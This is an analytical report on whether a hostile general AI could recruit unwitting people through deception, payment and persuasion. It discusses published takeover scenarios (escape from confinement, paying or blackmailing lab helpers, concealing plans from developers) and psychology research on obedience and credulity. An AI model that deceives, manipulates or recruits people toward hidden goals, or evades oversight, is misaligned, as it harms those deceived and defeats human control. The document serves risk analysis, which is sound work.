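# Could a general AI recruit people as unwitting agents through persuasion and media manipulation?

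## What would it mean to work for an AI without knowing it?

An unwitting agent is a person who does something useful to another party without knowing who that party is, what the act is for, or what it will cause. Smugglers and intelligence services have long used such people. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) think a capable enough AI system could also use them, and so do harm in the physical world without having a body.

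In an invented case, a courier named Dana gets a message from a firm called Northgate Logistics, offering her 40 dollars to collect an envelope from a print shop and deliver it to an office across town. Northgate has a registration number, a website and a polite dispatcher who answers within seconds, but no staff or premises. An AI system runs all of it. Dana delivers the envelope, gets her money and forgets about the job.

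Dana does not know who employs her, what her errand is for, or what it will cause. She mistakes Northgate for a small firm staffed by people. The errand is meant to discredit a safety inspector with his superiors. As a result, the inspector loses the case, his replacement misses a fault, and a plant that should have closed stays open.

These kinds of ignorance can occur separately. Suppose Northgate had posed as a campaign group and truthfully told Dana that the letter was meant to bring the inspector down. She would know the purpose but be wrong about the employer. Spies call this a false flag, which the CIA's *Spy Glossary* defines as "a deliberate misrepresentation of motives or identity". Or Dana might know that an AI had hired her, and why, but have no idea that a plant would stay open as a result. Nobody would have to lie to her for that to happen, and the AI may not have foreseen the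 outcome either.

Workers can be unaware that an AI has hired them even on a site that openly advertises jobs from AIs. RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, is a marketplace where AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) can offer jobs to people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) collected the 303 listings visible on one day that month. Ninety-nine were posted through channels built for software. The poster-type field was set to "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 of these, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether the poster was an AI. They also saw the task but not its purpose. The count does not prove that AI systems posted 99 jobs on their own, because a person can use the same channels, and a program that drives an ordinary web browser would pass for a person. The site is also smaller than some coverage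 suggests. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 job ads, but that figure probably counts places for workers, since the 303 listings offered 12,049 places between them.

The literal definition of an unwitting agent covers nearly everyone with a job, because a clerk seldom knows what a contract is for and nobody knows everything that an act will cause. The cases that matter here are those in which a fact the person didn't know would have changed their answer. Dana would have carried an envelope for a strange employer, but probably not if she had known it would keep a dangerous plant open.

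### Allies, accomplices and victims

An unwitting agent does not know she is working for an AI, and her help lasts only until she finds out. She may therefore be easy to recruit, but she is also easy to lose. Learning the truth would change little for other kinds of helper. A willing ally knows whom she serves and roughly why, and helps because she agrees. A paid accomplice knows, or has a fair idea, that the job is wrong and does it for the money. A coerced victim may know everything and hate it, but she complies because refusing would be worse for her. A front person, meaning a human who uses her office, company or following on an AI's behalf, could belong to any of these four groups.

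People also drift from one group to another. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal analysis of AI agents that hire people, Krook (2026) observes that someone who suspects a crime and deliberately avoids asking about it may count as wilfully ignorant, which can meet the "guilty mind" requirement for a conviction.

In criminal law, someone in Dana's position is called an innocent agent, meaning a person through whom someone else commits a crime. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*, a guide to the federal criminal code, describes an English case from 1840. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse a vial of poison and passed it off as medicine for the child. The nurse never used it, but her five-year-old son, whom the mother had never approached, found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The law treats the boy's act as the mother's. The label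 "innocent" is loose, because the Australian rule also covers people who act under threat.

The rule places blame on whoever set the act in motion, which may fail when that is an AI. Krook points out that an AI system has no legal personality and, in law, no mind that could be guilty. An AI agent could split a plan into tasks that each look harmless and give them to different people. If its user never intended a crime and the people who did the tasks knew nothing of the plan, there may be no one to convict. Krook proposes holding users and hired workers directly responsible, in some cases without proof of intent. That would give workers a reason to ask more questions, but it would also expose the people who know least about the plan to legal risk.

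### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and payment

Recruitment means getting a person to perform a task, whether by argument, deception, attachment, payment or threat. Persuasion means using communication to change what someone believes or does. This broad definition is close to the one in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), which covers both honest argument and manipulation. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) limits the term to changes of belief and does not require the persuader to intend the change, as most people would. Its example is a Google engineer who concluded in 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient, although nobody at Google had designed the chatbot to make him think so.

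Deception means causing a false belief on purpose. Manipulation is harder to define, but here it means influencing a person by misleading them or by exploiting a weakness in how they decide, so deception is a kind of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also treats deception this way, but *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that some philosophers instead consider manipulation a kind of deception.

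There is no agreed definition of manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes one influential view, that manipulation is hidden influence. This view leaves out nagging, a standard example of manipulation, because a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing. Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out nagging, while defining it as pressure leaves out the con artist. In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow combined the two, defining manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. This report follows his definition. The encyclopedia entry objects that such a definition does not explain what its two halves have in common. That is a fair objection to a theory of manipulation, but it matters less when the question is whether a tactic works and whether the target would notice.

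*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which concerns AI systems that influence one another, offers a practical way to tell the methods apart by what each changes in the target's decision. Persuasion makes the requested act the one the target prefers. Deception changes the facts the target reasons from, and coercion attaches penalties to the options. Payment fits the same scheme, since it adds a benefit to saying yes.

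Nobody argued with Dana, frightened her or changed her opinion on any subject. She ran the errand because she wanted 40 dollars. She falsely believed that Northgate was an ordinary firm, but it took little to convince her, because nearly every firm that had ever hired her was ordinary. The philosopher Joel Feinberg arranged the ways of getting people to act on a scale from outright compulsion down to enticement and simple requests. Dana's errand is at the mild end, where recruiting people need not involve changing their minds about anything that matters to them.

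The line between persuading people and paying them is not sharp. Burtell and Woodside report that the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues counted the ability to offer incentives, including money, among the things that make a persuader effective. Still, the distinction affects how to read the evidence. An AI could still hire a courier even if experiments showed that AI systems were very bad at changing minds. And proof that a chatbot can shift opinions on tax policy would not show that it can get anyone to carry an envelope.

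### Why an AI would need people at all

A general AI is an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, including planning over long periods. A hostile AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would oppose; the word does not imply hatred. Whether an AI would develop such goals is a separate question from what it would need if it did. It would need help with whatever it could not do itself. It has no hands and cannot walk past a security desk. The law treats it as software or property, so it cannot sign a lease, hold public office or open a bank account in its own name. Krook notes that an AI agent can hire through the usual freelance platforms only after a user has handed over card details or a login. Once it has hired someone, it can have that person drive a car, lift a box or judge whether food smells bad. Money may be the weakest of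 these barriers. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that RentAHuman pays workers in stablecoins, digital tokens whose value tracks an ordinary currency and which a program can hold without a bank. The site is probably a joke, according to the same article, but the payment method is real.

### How to read a persuasion experiment

Much of the evidence on whether AI systems can win people over comes from experiments with one basic design. In an invented example, researchers test whether a chatbot can get people to sign a petition. They randomly assign 2,000 people to two groups of 1,000. One group talks with a chatbot that argues for the petition. The other, the control group, does not receive the message being tested and instead talks with the same chatbot about cooking. Everyone then gets the chance to sign. In the control group, 300 people (30%) sign, compared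 with 340 (34%) in the group that heard the argument. The effect is the difference, 4 percentage points.

Without the control group, researchers would credit the chatbot with all 340 signatures, even though about 300 would have come in anyway. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, mood and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If people had chosen their own conversation, those who already liked the petition might have picked the chatbot that praised it.

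The same result can sound bigger or smaller depending on the measure. A rise of 4 percentage points from a base of 30% is a 13% increase in signatures. The persuasion rate is the share of people reached by a message, among those not already convinced, who change their behaviour because of it. Here 70% would not have signed unprompted, so the rate is 4 ÷ 70, or about 6%. If only half of the group had heard the argument, the same 4 points would imply a rate twice as high, because the extra signatures would have come from half as many people.

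Chance also affects the result. With a thousand people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from about 0 to 8 points, so the chatbot may have had no effect. With ten thousand in each group and the same percentages, the interval narrows to between 2.7 and 5.3 points.

Many experiments instead measure attitudes on a scale from 0 to 100. An effect of 4 points then means that the average answer was 4 points higher than in the control group. The average would be the same whether everyone moved by 4 points or only one person in ten moved by 40. The difference would matter a lot to a recruiter, because a few people who will act are more useful than thousands who become slightly more favorable.

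Participants in such a study have also agreed to take part and hear the message out, unlike strangers on the internet. Hovland's group warned that a person can seem persuaded but behave as before. Researchers cannot ethically set out to cause serious harm, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* raises the question of how far results from a benign setting carry over to harmful manipulation outside it.

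### From one errand to something that matters

Dana's errand was a single act. For a hostile AI to gain much from errands like it, five things have to go right, and evidence about one of them is only weak evidence about the others.

1. Reach people. The AI needs a channel to those who could help, such as a job site, an inbox or somebody else's following. Dana took one message. An influence operation, which is a coordinated and usually disguised effort to shape what a public believes or does, may need an audience of millions.
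2. Win their cooperation, by any of the methods above. Where the aim is to deceive someone into giving access, information or approval, security specialists call it social engineering.
3. Turn cooperation into action. People agree to things and then forget, arrive late, lose interest or do the job wrong. The nurse of 1840 had her instructions and did not carry them out.
4. Avoid exposure. Every recruit is also a witness, usually with messages and a payment record to show.
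5. Add the acts up to something that matters. A thousand delivered envelopes achieve nothing in particular unless they fit into a plan that needs them, and the plan has to survive the errands that fail.

Sending an offer to more people can get more errands done, but it also gives more people the chance to report it. Suppose an offer reaches 10,000 people, 2% accept, and half of those do as asked. That makes 100 completed errands, but it also leaves 9,800 people who saw the offer and did not accept it, any of whom might report it.

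## Why do some researchers expect a hostile AI to recruit people?

Writers on AI risk were describing machines that recruit people well before chatbots could hold a conversation. Their scenarios differ in how capable the AI has to be and in how many people it needs, but most of them rest on the same argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Some future general AI will be hostile, and it will plan over long periods to get what it wants.
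2. Its plans will require things in the physical world, or inside institutions, that it cannot do with the software and machines it controls.
3. People can do those things, and some of them will do so over the internet for an employer they have misjudged.
4. The AI will be good enough at finding such people and at persuading, deceiving, threatening or paying them.
5. Recruiting them will serve its plans better than the alternatives, such as hacking a robot or waiting, even allowing for the risk that somebody talks.

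Conclusion: a hostile AI will probably recruit people, and some of them will be unwitting agents.

Events could prove any of the five premises wrong, but the evidence for them is very uneven. Plenty of evidence shows that people will work for an employer they have misjudged, since human recruiters have long relied on it. Researchers can partly test how persuasive AI systems are by experimenting on existing ones. An AI would need people to do physical work today, but that need will shrink as laboratories and factories automate. The premise about hostility concerns systems that nobody has built yet, so the case for it is mostly theoretical. The last premise is partly a matter of definition, since a good planner is more or less one that picks the means that best serve its goal, but whether recruitment would be that means depends on the alternatives and the risk of exposure.

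Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, should give the conclusion only about 33%. The 80% figure is invented, but it illustrates how a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step towards it is likely. A false premise would not always make people safer, though. An AI that already controlled enough robots would not need to recruit anyone, but it would be no less dangerous.

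TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, a web page that pairs a takeover story with the capabilities it requires, claims only that such scenarios become possible once AI systems have those capabilities. To predict that an AI would attempt such a takeover, one also needs the premises about its goals and its alternatives.

### A few helpers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known early version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six abilities that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: hacking, strategy, technology research, making money, improving its own intelligence and social manipulation. An AI could use social manipulation to recruit human supporters or talk governments and organisations into some course of action. It could also persuade its developers to let it out if they had confined it to an isolated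 computer. Bostrom called such abilities "superpowers". According to *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

In Bostrom's takeover story, the AI recruits people during a period of covert preparation, when it is already far more intelligent than any human but pretends to be docile. It could also act outside computers by hacking robots and automated laboratories, or by making money online to buy services and influence. Bostrom adds that the AI would not adopt a plan so bad that people today could foresee its failure. That is a fair assumption about a very good planner, but it does not show that a workable plan exists. It also makes the story hard to test, because defenders can answer any flaw in a particular plan by saying that the AI would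 have chosen a different one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, tried to show that a confined AI would persuade its human keepers to release it. He played the AI in informal text-chat games and reported that some volunteers who had meant to keep him in let him out. Only a handful of people played and he did not publish the transcripts, so outsiders cannot tell what changed the volunteers' minds or whether the same approach would work on guards with something real to lose.

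In a later scenario, from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an AI with internet access needs only one recruit. It bribes or persuades someone to do a piece of laboratory work, and this person "has no idea they're dealing with an AGI", an artificial general intelligence. The AI needs this help only once, to get from software to machinery of its own. It can then develop the technology further without humans and use it to kill everyone. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound, meaning that a very capable AI might find a better plan but would have at least this one. Like Dana, the recruit is wrong about the employer, the purpose and the consequences.

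Bostrom's book retells an older version of this scenario, in which the AI pays, blackmails or fools its helper. He comments that this step requires only human intelligence, since people talk gullible strangers on the internet into following instructions every day. That seems right, and it means the doubtful part of the scenario is the technology. Critics point out that new technology usually takes specialised equipment, long testing and know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. If they are right, the AI would have to recruit a large staff for years of work, which is much harder than recruiting one person for an errand. Fooling one stranger into one task is also weak evidence for Yudkowsky's broader claim that a system becomes dangerous once it can "treat humans as manipulable machinery" and has any two-way channel to them.

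In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines a great many AI systems, each about as capable as a person working remotely from a computer. He does not assume that they are much smarter than people. He estimates that the computing power needed to train the first such system could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for a year, which would be equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

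People could switch off the servers these copies run on, so the copies would seek premises that were safe from shutdown. Human allies could provide them by renting servers and buying property in their own names, and the authorities would see only human-owned property. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could win allies through manipulation, deception and blackmail, but also through sincere promises to treat them better once the AIs were in charge. The AIs might also use threats to recruit political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs.

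Some of these allies would help knowingly, since somebody who accepts a promise of good treatment after a takeover has a fair idea of who is asking and why. But an honest offer is much riskier to make than Dana's was, because anyone who turns it down has heard about the plan.

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs are hostile and work together. He compares them to a vast population of skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet, and thinks we should worry if those people were trying to bring down civilisation. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that software without a body must be harmless, but it does not help us judge whether hundreds of millions of AI systems would share a goal, or could agree on one without anybody noticing.

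In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The middle part of the book tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its developer's control. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a supplement on the book's website, says that a superintelligent AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". The supplement also mentions robots, which the AI might take over by hacking or social engineering, or simply be given by an AI company.

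Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* notes that the authors present Sable's story as one example of how things could go. Another supplement, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, explains that they wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have. The number matters because blocking one route is little use if nine others stay open. But if all ten require the AI to operate unnoticed for months, one good method of detection could close them all. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and a video retelling* mentions that Sable can also reason in raw numbers instead of words, which the most powerful models of the day did not do. That would make it harder for developers to spot a recruitment plan by reading the AI's reasoning.

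### Anyone willing, or one person in particular

Recruiting a helper is much easier if any helper will do. Suppose one person in a thousand would accept a strange job offer, and people decide independently. An AI that approached 3,000 people would have a 95% chance of finding at least one who accepts. It could be quite unpersuasive and still succeed, because it only has to find the person most willing to say yes, though each person who refused would be a possible witness. An equally skilled AI that needed help from one particular laboratory manager would fail 999 times in 1,000.

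*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a hostile AI would have reason to target particular people, starting with the heads of AI companies. It reasons that these executives tend to expect good outcomes from AI and are biased in favour of things they helped to create. An AI might therefore only have to convince its own maker that it is benevolent. The executive would know she was talking to an AI, but she would still be an unwitting agent if she gave it more freedom without knowing how it would use that freedom.

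The essay relies on hard-to-check guesses about the personalities of a few named people. Chief executives also rarely decide alone. Colleagues, directors and safety staff work with the same system and can object, so the AI might have to persuade several people who talk to one another. But it would not have to find them or invent a company to explain why it was contacting them, because talking to the system is part of their job.

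### Whole populations

Persuading a whole population is a different task. Bostrom describes a country with a large lead in AI that gets other nations to disarm voluntarily through an extremely effective propaganda campaign for global unity. The campaign has to win over a great majority of each population. The persuader here is a state, which may even mean well, but a hostile AI could in principle attempt something similar.

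An AI that needs a majority has to persuade ordinary voters, including many who start out opposed, not just the most willing people. It also has to do this in public, where rivals can hear the message and answer it. But each person has to do less. They may only need to vote a certain way or stop objecting to something, rather than handle a mysterious package.

An idea also has to appeal to people to spread. A movement that openly served an AI's own strange goals would compete badly with more popular ideas. The AI would do better to attach its aims to a popular cause, such as peace or cheap energy. But then it could ask its followers only for things that fit the cover story, and a demand that didn't fit might drive many of them away.

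### Persuasion without a schemer

A third version of the argument doesn't require a hostile AI. In the essay *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) asked what would happen if people and organisations got steadily better software for influencing one another. He described six kinds of tool. "Analyzers" test which messages work on which groups, as advertisers and political campaigns already do. "Feeders" choose what people see, as search engines and news feeds do. A chatbot talks to the target directly, and a "coach" studies the target and tells a human user what to say. The last two, which are more exotic, are drugs that make people suggestible and inputs designed to make another AI change its beliefs or switch sides. Kokotajlo presumed that such inputs would not work on humans.

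Kokotajlo thought these tools could improve a lot because human persuaders get so little practice with any one kind of person. A complicated approach might work well on, say, retired teachers who distrust banks, but no salesperson meets enough of them to find out. Software could learn this from records of millions of conversations and keep adjusting its approach as results came in. Even small gains might matter. Kokotajlo gives the example of an analyzer that makes a group's ideas spread 10% better. If that advantage applied every time people passed an idea on, after 20 rounds the idea would have spread nearly seven times as far as a rival that started out equally popular. In practice the gap would eventually stop growing, because both ideas would run out of new people to reach.

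He thought the main users would be ideological movements, which would use the tools to convert outsiders and keep their own members loyal. Larger movements have more money and data, so he expected the world to end up with fewer and stronger ideologies. He thought it possible but unlikely that the truth would win if every side had excellent software for making arguments, because the internet did not seem to have had that effect over the previous two decades.

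Kokotajlo labelled the essay as speculation. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually while defences improved too, leaving society somewhat worse at reasoning together, but he did not rule out more extreme outcomes. He gave a 5% chance that the problem would matter more than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

The question of an "AI takeover" in the essay's subtitle is a stretch. People who spread a software-optimised message may not know what shaped their views, but they are serving a human movement and often agree with it. The essay's relevance to recruitment is more indirect. As Kokotajlo points out, a society that reasons badly would be slower to notice a hostile AI and agree on a response. If one did appear, persuasive software might also already be in wide use, and audiences might be used to taking advice from it.

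### Does intelligence bring social skill?

The versions with a hostile AI require it to be good at dealing with people. A general AI would arguably have this skill by definition, since selling, negotiating and managing staff by email are all intellectual work. But the first extremely capable AI systems might not fully fit that definition. They might be excellent at programming but very bad at negotiating, and an argument that assumed social skill would not apply to them.

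Bostrom gives a better reason to expect an AI to have social skills. He grants that it might start out good at mathematics and programming but bad with people. He argues that if it was also good at AI research, it could give itself the abilities it lacked, including empathy and political judgement. This works if research is all the AI needs to gain those abilities. If it also needs practice with people, it would still have to get that practice, possibly while its developers were watching.

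The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether more intelligence brings correspondingly more power. Bostrom had argued that humans dominate the planet because their brains are slightly better than those of other animals. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, Davis replied that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity had occurred before humans appeared, without bringing such power. He asked whether a superintelligent machine might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. The reading-group notes add that humans may owe their power more to storing and passing on knowledge than to general intelligence. Even then, AI systems might gain power, because they can store and copy information very well.

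A more specific objection is that social skill takes years of practice with people, and many intelligent people never become good at it. An AI cannot learn to win a stranger's trust by playing against itself, the way it can learn Go, where the rules are fixed and each game has a clear winner. Sceptics also point to leaders such as Napoleon, who inspired obedience through their physical presence and record of success, which would be hard for an AI to match by text or video.

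The usual reply is that AI systems already get something like this practice. Developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, including arguments, apologies, sales pitches and scams. They then train the models further on feedback, for example by having people rate answers and making the preferred kind more likely. A model can learn what people like to hear even if nobody sets out to teach it manipulation. Chatbots also talk to millions of people, far more than any human could meet, and developers can use records of those conversations to train later models.

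This reply is convincing for short conversations, where experiments have begun to measure how persuasive AI systems are. It is weaker for anything that takes months, because written text often records what somebody said but not whether it worked. Someone who rates an answer a minute after reading it teaches the model what sounds good, but not how to keep a nervous accomplice from going to the police months later. Companies do have reason to train for longer relationships, since an AI agent that can manage contractors or keep customers for years would be worth a lot of money.

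The force of the objection depends on what the AI wants people to do. A hostile AI might well need some of Napoleon's talents to lead a mass movement, but the one that hired Dana needed only a plausible company, clear instructions and 40 dollars.

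## How easily are people deceived or led?

Dana never asked whether Northgate Logistics was a real firm. Psychologists have studied several habits that could explain why, or that could lead someone to do much more than run an errand. People tend to take statements at face value, believe what they have heard before, obey authority, agree to a large favour after a small one, and grow attached to whoever keeps them company. Each habit has been studied in a well-known experiment, though decades of follow-up research have made most of those experiments look less dramatic.

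### Taking people at their word

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. Levine (2014), in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)*, presented this as a useful habit, since most people are honest most of the time. According to the theory, the possibility of a lie does not even occur to people in this default state. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, points out that psychologists often have an assistant pose as a fellow participant in their experiments, and the real participants almost never suspect it.

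People who are told to look for lies do only slightly better than if they guessed. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged, without training or equipment, whether strangers were lying. Usually half of the statements were lies, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The judges got 54% right. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, so they believed more than half of the lies.

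Hardly anyone seems to have a gift for detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports on a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo, in which the best individual scores, about 75%, were no higher than lucky guessing would produce. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. The task is hard because no sign of lying is very informative, since some honest people look shifty and some liars look sincere. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) examined the popular explanation that people look for the wrong signs, such as averted eyes, but Levine notes that in its data people relied more on the more informative signs. Warning people to expect lies doesn't help much, because they catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths.

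Believing nearly everything is still sensible where lies are rare. If one statement in twenty is false, someone who believes them all is right 95% of the time, while someone who judges each one as accurately as Bond and DePaulo's participants did is right about 60% of the time.

A rival theory holds that people reason from whatever evidence they have, including how common lying is in the setting, rather than believing others by default. Levine and Street write in *Lie–truth judgments* that the two theories often predict the same behaviour.

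The 54% figure is a poor guide to how long a lie will go undetected outside the laboratory, where people can check facts, ask who stands to gain, and draw on what they already know. Levine says they detect lies much better when they can do these things. An AI writing to strangers therefore gains little from having no face to give it away. It needs a story that fits whatever the target might look up, which is why Northgate has a website and a registration number. The target also has many more chances to check if the deception lasts for months.

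### Believing what one has heard before

In 1977 Lynn Hasher and her colleagues asked people to judge statements such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later the same people judged a mix of old and new statements. As *That's just like, your opinion, man* recounts, they rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

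Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. The pattern of results suggested that small studies finding no effect were missing from the record. After correcting for this, they estimated that repeating a statement raised its truth rating by 0.37 standard deviations. This roughly means that a repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

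The effect of repetition was smaller for news headlines, at 0.17. It fell to 0.10, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, when participants judged whether a statement was true the first time they saw it. When participants had some indication that a statement was false, repetition made them believe it less on average. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* that repetition made advertising claims more believable, except when people were concentrating on accuracy.

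Like the truth default, believing repeated statements more readily may be a reasonable habit. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* argues that repetition is evidence when a source is mostly reliable. In an experiment with 4,947 people, repetition increased belief much less among those who saw mostly false statements.

The limits of repetition's effect on belief are less certain. Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, report that repetition increases belief even in implausible claims and claims that contradict what people know, whereas Ye and colleagues note that it does not reliably do so for extremely implausible ones. The experiments mostly ask people to rate trivia and headlines. An AI could use repetition to make an invented firm seem familiar, but slightly higher ratings in these experiments are weak evidence that people would agree to work for it.

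### Obeying orders

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were helping with a study of memory. Each had to give another man, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising to 450. The learner worked for Milgram and the shocks were fake. In the first version, 26 of 40 men continued to 450 volts.

Most people remember that 65%, but Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 in which obeying meant continuing to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% did so, and the rate depended heavily on the set-up.

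| Version | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person pressed the switch | 37 of 40 |
| First version, learner out of sight and not crying out | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Experimenter left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter left, giving a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow "teachers" refused | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chose the voltage | 1 of 40 |

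An AI might achieve the obedience rate in the top row by giving each person a task far removed from the harm. But it would never be in the room with them, and obedience dropped sharply when the experimenter was out of the room.

Ethics rules now prevent a full repeat of Milgram's experiment, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, tested 70 adults and stopped them at 150 volts, when the learner first protests. He chose that point because 79% of Milgram's participants who had gone past it went on to the end. Medical Xpress (2008) reports that 70% of Burger's participants were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's, a difference that could be due to chance. If 79% of those had also gone on to the end, about 55% of Burger's participants would have reached 450 volts. Seeing one other person refuse made little difference in Burger's study, whereas seeing two people refuse reduced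 obedience in Milgram's.

Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, ran a version of Milgram's obedience experiment in Poland, stopping at 150 volts. Of the 40 people who only tested the learner, 90% pressed every switch. Of the 40 who had first taught him the material, 77.5% did, though this difference could be due to chance.

Psychologists disagree about why participants continued. Milgram thought they entered an "agentic state", seeing themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feeling fully responsible. Haslam and Reicher, in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (2012), think participants continued because they believed in the study's scientific purpose. They point out that people tended to go along when the experimenter said the experiment required it, but typically refused when he told them they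 had no choice.

Grzyb and Dolinski reply that the "no choice" order broke an earlier promise that participants could leave at any time, so it would have provoked refusals in any case. They also cite a study in which people obeyed just as often when the experimenter presented the task as commercial market research. Another explanation they discuss is that people obey because they dread a confrontation. On average, 55% obeyed to the end in versions where stopping meant defying the experimenter to his face, compared with 11% where it didn't.

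If people obey because they believe in a cause, an AI recruiter needs a good cause, which it can describe in writing. If they obey to avoid an awkward scene, recruiting them is much harder, because anyone can stop answering messages.

*Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) cites archival research showing that many participants in Milgram's experiments doubted the shocks were real, and that Milgram had adjusted the procedure until it produced high compliance. That is a good reason to distrust his exact percentages, but people have also obeyed in experiments with real but mild shocks. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers in such experiments disobeyed her orders.

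Milgram's result is disturbing because people apparently thought they were hurting someone and carried on. A recruiter would need that kind of obedience from a knowing accomplice, but not from Dana, who wasn't under orders and, as far as she knew, wasn't hurting anyone.

### Small requests and large ones

Salespeople have long believed that someone who grants a small favour will find it harder to refuse a bigger one. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested this "foot-in-the-door" technique on housewives in California. They first asked some of the women a few questions about household soap by phone. A few days later they asked whether a team of men could spend two hours going through the women's cupboards to list the products in them. About 53% of the women who had been asked about soap agreed, compared with 22% of those who had not had the first call.

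In 1975, Robert Cialdini and his colleagues tested whether people are more likely to agree to a request after refusing a larger one. They asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years, and everybody refused. They then asked the same students to take a group to the zoo for an afternoon, and half agreed. When the zoo trip was the only request, 17% agreed.

Later studies usually found much smaller effects. In a 1983 review of foot-in-the-door research by Arthur Beaman and colleagues, nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect. Meta-analyses of the two techniques typically find correlations with compliance of about 0.1 to 0.2. A correlation of 0.1 is like raising agreement from 45% to 55%. For Cialdini's technique, a 2012 meta-analysis by Thomas Feeley and colleagues found a small effect on whether people agreed to a request, but no clear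 effect on whether they carried it out.

Starting with a small request could help a recruiter even if it had no psychological effect, because it would identify people who are already willing to do such things. Someone who has delivered one odd envelope is probably more willing than most to deliver another. A scientist needs a control group to tell whether the first request influenced people or only identified the willing ones, but a recruiter has no reason to care which.

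### Loneliness and attachment to machines

Lonely people seem more likely to treat objects as company. In 2008 Nicholas Epley and colleagues found that lonelier people attributed more human qualities, such as intentions and emotions, to gadgets like an alarm clock that rolls away from its owner. Jennifer Bartz and colleagues found the same link in 2016, although anxiety about close relationships predicted it better than loneliness did.

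In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the subjects of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk, so it is unclear whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people talked more.

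Neither line of research tested whether people attached to a chatbot would do something risky for it. If they would, their attachment could be more useful to a hostile AI than a clever disguise, because they already know they are talking to a machine.

### Hidden messages and personality profiles

Subliminal messages, which are shown or played too briefly or faintly for anyone to notice, have a reputation for bypassing people's judgement altogether. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised popcorn and Coca-Cola sales at a cinema by flashing instructions on the screen. He later admitted that he had too little data to support the claim.

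Better experiments on subliminal messages have found weak effects or none. In 1991, Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues gave volunteers self-help tapes with hidden messages meant to improve either memory or self-esteem, and secretly swapped half of the labels. Neither message worked, but many listeners thought they had improved in whatever the label promised. In 2006, Johan Karremans and his colleagues got people to choose a brand of iced tea more often by flashing its name, but this worked only on people who were already thirsty. Such an effect is somewhat useful for selling tea, but much less useful for getting people to act against their interests.

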